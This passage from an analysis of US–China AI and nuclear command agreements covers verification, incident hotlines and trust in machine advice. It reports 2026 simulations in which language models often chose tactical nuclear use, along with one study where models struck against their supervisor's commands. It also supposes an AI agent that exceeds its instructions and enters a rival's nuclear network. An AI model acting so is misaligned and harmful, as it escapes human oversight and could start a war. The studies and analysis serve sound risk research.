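These answers come from people in one country who were asked about an imaginary war with Russia as the aggressor, so they can't show how Xi or an American president would react. Respondents also knew for certain that the system was on, which a real government would not. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they found that explicit nuclear threats of either kind increased public support for military spending. But even a small advantage from automation would mean that countries give something up by keeping the Lima promise. An automated threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a leader who wanted to use one would have to break the promise in public.

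In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. It made no significant difference to the estimates of members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz think policymakers may have more faith in the testing a government would do before deploying such a system. If so, the people closest to real decisions may be less wary of automation than the public is.

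Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied trust in machine advice more directly in 2024, by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results suggest that a short training course could make officers worse at questioning a machine, although the participants were ordinary adults who were not making nuclear decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that there were still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or escalate a war.

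### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested the machines. Two studies from 2026 put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War, in 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and then choosing one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the intention. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

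Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for nuclear command, because real nuclear decisions have a time limit. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. The samples are also small. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 86 per cent means 12 out of 14.

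According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use. AI models could still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. To study how, the researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and some of the wording. They put every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

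The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. The country being advised affected the rate more than added sentences about the danger to the state's survival did. The average rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

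The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A leader who received one recommendation would not know that the same software might have advised the opposite if asked again.

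Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which looks far more dangerous in Payne's, partly because Payne counted games in which a model ever used a nuclear weapon, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's models also played many turns against an opponent that bluffed and could beat them, while Jensen's answered one multiple-choice question at a time. The rate of nuclear use evidently depends heavily on the test's design, so neither figure predicts what a model would do in a real command centre.

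The studies have other limits as tests of nuclear command.

- The models were general-purpose products. A military system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it could behave differently. Software that classifies radar tracks may not be a language model at all.
- Neither study included human players for comparison. An earlier war game about a US–China crisis, by Lamparth and colleagues, did, and its models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But that game had no nuclear options.
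- The scenarios were fictional or generalised, and nobody has records of a nuclear war against which to check the answers.

Most importantly, these studies leave out the human decision-maker. Payne's models acted as leaders, and the models in the benchmark gave advice that no leader read. Fujimoto and Benz cite another simulation, by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands, but that supervisor was also part of the test. None of these studies measured how often a real president or chairman of the Central Military Commission would reject bad advice with a few minutes left to decide. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how people and models make decisions together, and collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios.

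## Checking the promise and handling incidents

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on what human control means, each would still have to decide whether to believe the other. The Lima promise included no way to check it. TechRadar reported on 28 November 2026 that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

### Counting missiles and inspecting software

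*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked limits on each other's missiles. Under some treaties, they only watched each other with satellites and, presumably, spies. Under stricter ones, each government also declared the number, type and location of the weapons covered, and the other sent inspectors, who mostly took simple measurements. The strictest systems have no known major failures. Perry World House notes that New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

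These methods work because missiles are large and slow to build. An inspector who counts ten at a base on Monday can be fairly sure there won't be fifty on Tuesday. He could be sure of very little after inspecting software. A government could show him a version that waits for human approval and run a copy without that step in another bunker, or show him the real system and remove the step an hour after he left. Even if the government kept running the code it had shown him, he couldn't tell from the code whether the officer at the keyboard thinks about each warning or approves everything.

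Baker is fairly hopeful about verifying treaties that limit the training of large AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that inspectors could find. But an automatic launch trigger doesn't need such chips or data centres. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand with 1980s electronics, so a system for tracking advanced chips could miss a modern equivalent.

A proper inspection would also be dangerous for the country that allowed it. Inspectors would have to learn how orders travel, how crews recognise a genuine one, and what happens when a link fails, which is roughly what an attacker would want to know. Baker points out that governments have accepted considerable exposure before, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear bases were. But an attacker who found a flaw in command software might be able to disable many missiles at once, which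 knowing the location of silos does not do by itself. China would have more to fear because its force is smaller, though the Pentagon would probably not want PLA engineers in its own network either.

### Is an unchecked promise worth anything?

A sceptic would doubt the value of a promise that is so hard to check. Baker argues in general terms that when verification is weak, a government worries less about getting caught, has more reason to break the rule before its rival does, and is harder to stop. Americans in the unofficial nuclear talks objected to a no-first-use pledge on similar grounds, saying nobody could verify it. Washington then asked Beijing for a promise about AI that was at least as hard to check.

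Baker's reasoning depends on a stated assumption about what the governments want. The invented scores below show how much that assumption matters. Each row describes a different kind of government, and higher scores are better for that government.

| Type of government | Both keep the promise | Only it breaks the promise | Both break it | Only its rival breaks it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
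| Wants automation | 10 | 12 | 4 | 0 | Break |
| Would automate only out of fear | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Depends on trust |
| Distrusts automation in any case | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | Keep |

Without inspection, a promise from a government that wants automation is worthless, because that government does better by breaking it whatever its rival does. Inspection would add little if the government distrusts automation, since it would then do better by keeping the promise regardless of its rival's choice.

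The frightened government has to guess whether its rival is keeping the promise. If *p* is the chance that it is, the government scores 10*p* on average by keeping the promise too and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by breaking it. Keeping it is better when *p* is more than two-thirds.

For now, both governments seem to distrust automation for their own reasons, as MacCarthy and Schonander argued. But a government could become frightened if warning times shrank, or if it came to expect an attack on its leaders. It would then automate if it was 60 per cent sure of its rival and hold back if it was 75 per cent sure. Talks cannot prove that a rival is complying, but they might supply the missing 15 points. (They could also lower confidence, if one side kept dodging the questions.)

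Talks can also prevent misunderstandings when both sides are keeping the promise. If China put new AI into its early-warning system, the Pentagon might mistake this for a step towards automatic launch. A short explanation from China could correct that with little burden on either side.

### What could stand in for inspection

Shared definitions would be a sensible start, because a government cannot accuse its rival of breaking a rule if the two have not agreed on what it means. The US and China have made little progress on them. Asked in Shenzhen what minimal safeguards on AI would involve, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

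The two governments have not agreed on a name for the technology. The White House announced in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Beijing replied that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept using the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The name hardly matters, but Washington announced an agreement when Beijing was apparently being polite, and the same could easily happen with the term "human control".

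The two militaries could also exchange doctrine. Each could describe which steps in its nuclear command require a person, what that person sees, and who decides if the leaders are dead, without giving away codes or locations. Either could lie, but the lie would have to be consistent with its exercises, its training manuals and whatever the other side's spies found out. The last time the United States attempted such an exchange, on cyber operations, it briefed the PLA and got nothing in return. Perry World House sees one advantage in AI's commercial origins, which is that some standards for testing it are already public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without describing secret programmes.

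Notification rules and hotlines are for accidents. The rules set out in advance which incidents each side must report, and a hotline carries the report. With only a hotline, officials would have to decide during an emergency whether an incident was worth a call.

### Lonergan's standard

Lonergan argues that the September 2026 agreements should be judged as confidence-building measures. They would clearly fail as arms control, because they contain no enforcement or verification, would not slow either country's work on AI, and would leave the balance of power between the two unchanged. She asks whether the agreements could make the rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. She thinks there is some basis for this, because both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions even as they compete over the technology.

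This is the right category, but the standard is lenient because almost any meeting could count as communication. A stricter test would be whether either side learns something new, or answers when the other calls.

Lonergan cites Cold War precedents for such measures. Washington and Moscow set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The 1971 agreement is probably the better model for AI because it established what to report as well as how to report it.

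Lonergan cautions that the politics and the technology have changed, creating new difficulties as well as new opportunities. The Soviet Union came to have an arsenal comparable to America's, and its leaders had been through a nuclear crisis with Washington. China has a much smaller force and has usually treated openness as a danger. An AI agent inside a network also lacks the obvious owner that a stray missile has, and may belong to a military, a company or a criminal.

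The two governments may not worry about the same incidents. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to Party rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to report or complain about a model that spreads forbidden political material, but Americans would not consider that an incident.

Perry World House thinks people often exaggerate the obstacles specific to new technology. AI models change every few months, but militaries take years to adopt them, so an agreement need not be out of date by the time it is signed. This seems right for nuclear command, which changes slowly, but it is less reassuring about hacking tools, which an AI agent can use against a command network even if the network's owner has adopted no new technology.

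### The dialogue and the channel of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, in New York. Lonergan reports that the American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent and He met again in Washington on 23 September. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two men, as the lead officials, had held the first talks on AI under the trade consultations, according to World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*.

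Trump and Xi approved the plan that week. The American announcement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its points. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its list of results on 26 September.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
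| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Nuclear command | No mention | No mention |
| Military crisis communication | No mention | A memorandum to follow soon |

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The emphasis on pre-release testing suggests that he was thinking mainly of commercial AI. As reported, the speech neither excludes military systems nor commits either government to discuss them.

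Beijing accepted the arrangement but showed little enthusiasm for its form. On 28 September a journalist suggested to the Chinese Foreign Ministry that the narrow focus on safety and warnings was more American than Chinese. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to stay in touch through the dialogue.

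Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

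It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet happened. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government could count it as the exchange. In a CNBC interview reported by The Straits Times, Bessent described what the leaders had agreed but did not mention a separate session between officials. A conversation between the presidents that left out the definitions would be a poor substitute for such a session.

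Neither military has been announced as a participant in the dialogue. The two militaries have a separate track, which Beijing described alongside the eight agreed points. Kenyan broadcaster KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders also wanted the militaries to keep talking regularly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement of Chinese state-media material. It is not clear whether they have since signed the memorandum, or whether it covers AI.

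Treasury's lead makes some sense. Bessent and He were in their eighth round of trade consultations, so they have the kind of working relationship the Pentagon has wanted with the PLA for decades. Treasury is also a reasonable place to handle a commercial model that attacks banks. But neither Treasury nor He's team runs its country's nuclear command network, and the officers in both countries who would first notice an intrusion are not part of the talks.

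The arrangement also ties AI to trade. Washington and Beijing extended their tariff truce only until 10 January 2027, and if the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. China has often suspended military contacts over arms sales to Taiwan, and suspending a trade official's contacts over tariffs would be even more natural.

### Proposals from Brookings and Fudan

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more specific ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times summarises what each proposed.

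- Sisson wanted only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

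Sisson and Jiang agree that no machine should attack a nuclear command network on its own initiative. This is their most useful point because the Lima sentence leaves the question open. They differ mainly in how much they would add to that rule. Sisson's proposal assigns authority, and each government could adopt it through its own orders. Jiang's includes a shared definition and a hotline, which the two countries would have to negotiate. He worries that without a shared definition, the two governments could use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

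A victim could not easily tell whether either rule had been broken, because an attack that a general ordered may look exactly like one that software started by itself. Both rules also appear to let a human order such an attack, which could be just as dangerous in a crisis. Their main value would be to give each military a reason to restrict its own agents, and to make its claim of an accident more believable when an agent escaped its control.

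Neither government has endorsed the proposals. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department would be the obvious office to handle them, since it covers both AI and nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility. But both governments assigned the September dialogue to trade officials.

### An agent in the wrong network

A hypothetical case shows roughly how the channel would have to work. During a military cyber exercise, an American AI agent exceeds its instructions and enters a Chinese network that carries orders to missile units.

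1. Chinese operators notice the intrusion. They cannot tell an accident from the start of an attack, and their own defensive software may already be responding. Jiang warns that the other side could mistake such a response for an attack too.
2. Someone in the United States realises that the agent is American. If the exercise team has lost track of it, Washington may first hear about it from Beijing. If it belonged to a company, the company would have to tell the government.
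3. Washington sends an alert. If Treasury holds the line, the officers running the exercise have to brief Treasury, which contacts He's office, which then has to reach the Central Military Commission.
4. Beijing acknowledges the alert and asks questions. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that this would happen quickly. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".
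5. Beijing decides whether to believe the explanation.

The last step is difficult because a government that had attacked deliberately would also call the attack an accident. Suppose Chinese officers put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. If guilty and innocent governments are equally likely to deny intent without offering evidence, such a denial gives the officers no reason to change their estimate.

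A message that identified the agent and explained how to expel it would be much stronger evidence of an accident, because an attacker who sent one would give up its access. Suppose that 80 of 100 incidents are accidents and 20 are attacks, and that an innocent government would send such a message 80 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent. The accidents would produce 64 messages and the attacks 2, so about 3 per cent of the messages would come from an attacker. Washington would still hesitate to send one, since the details would show Beijing how the agent got in.

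When tensions are low and most of its warheads are in storage, China could probably wait for a good explanation of an incident, but in a crisis it might have only minutes.

The reverse case, in which a Chinese agent enters the American network, is more worrying because the missiles at risk would already be armed and ready, and the explanation would have to come from Beijing. After Beijing's silence over the balloon in 2023, Washington could not count on getting an explanation in time.

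The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a first message that a duty officer may send without asking anyone. Jiang suggests that a government could use a hotline to tell the other side that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The officer could send only the last of these before anyone knew the facts. It would not commit Beijing to anything, but the officer would need to trust that his superiors would not punish him for sending it.
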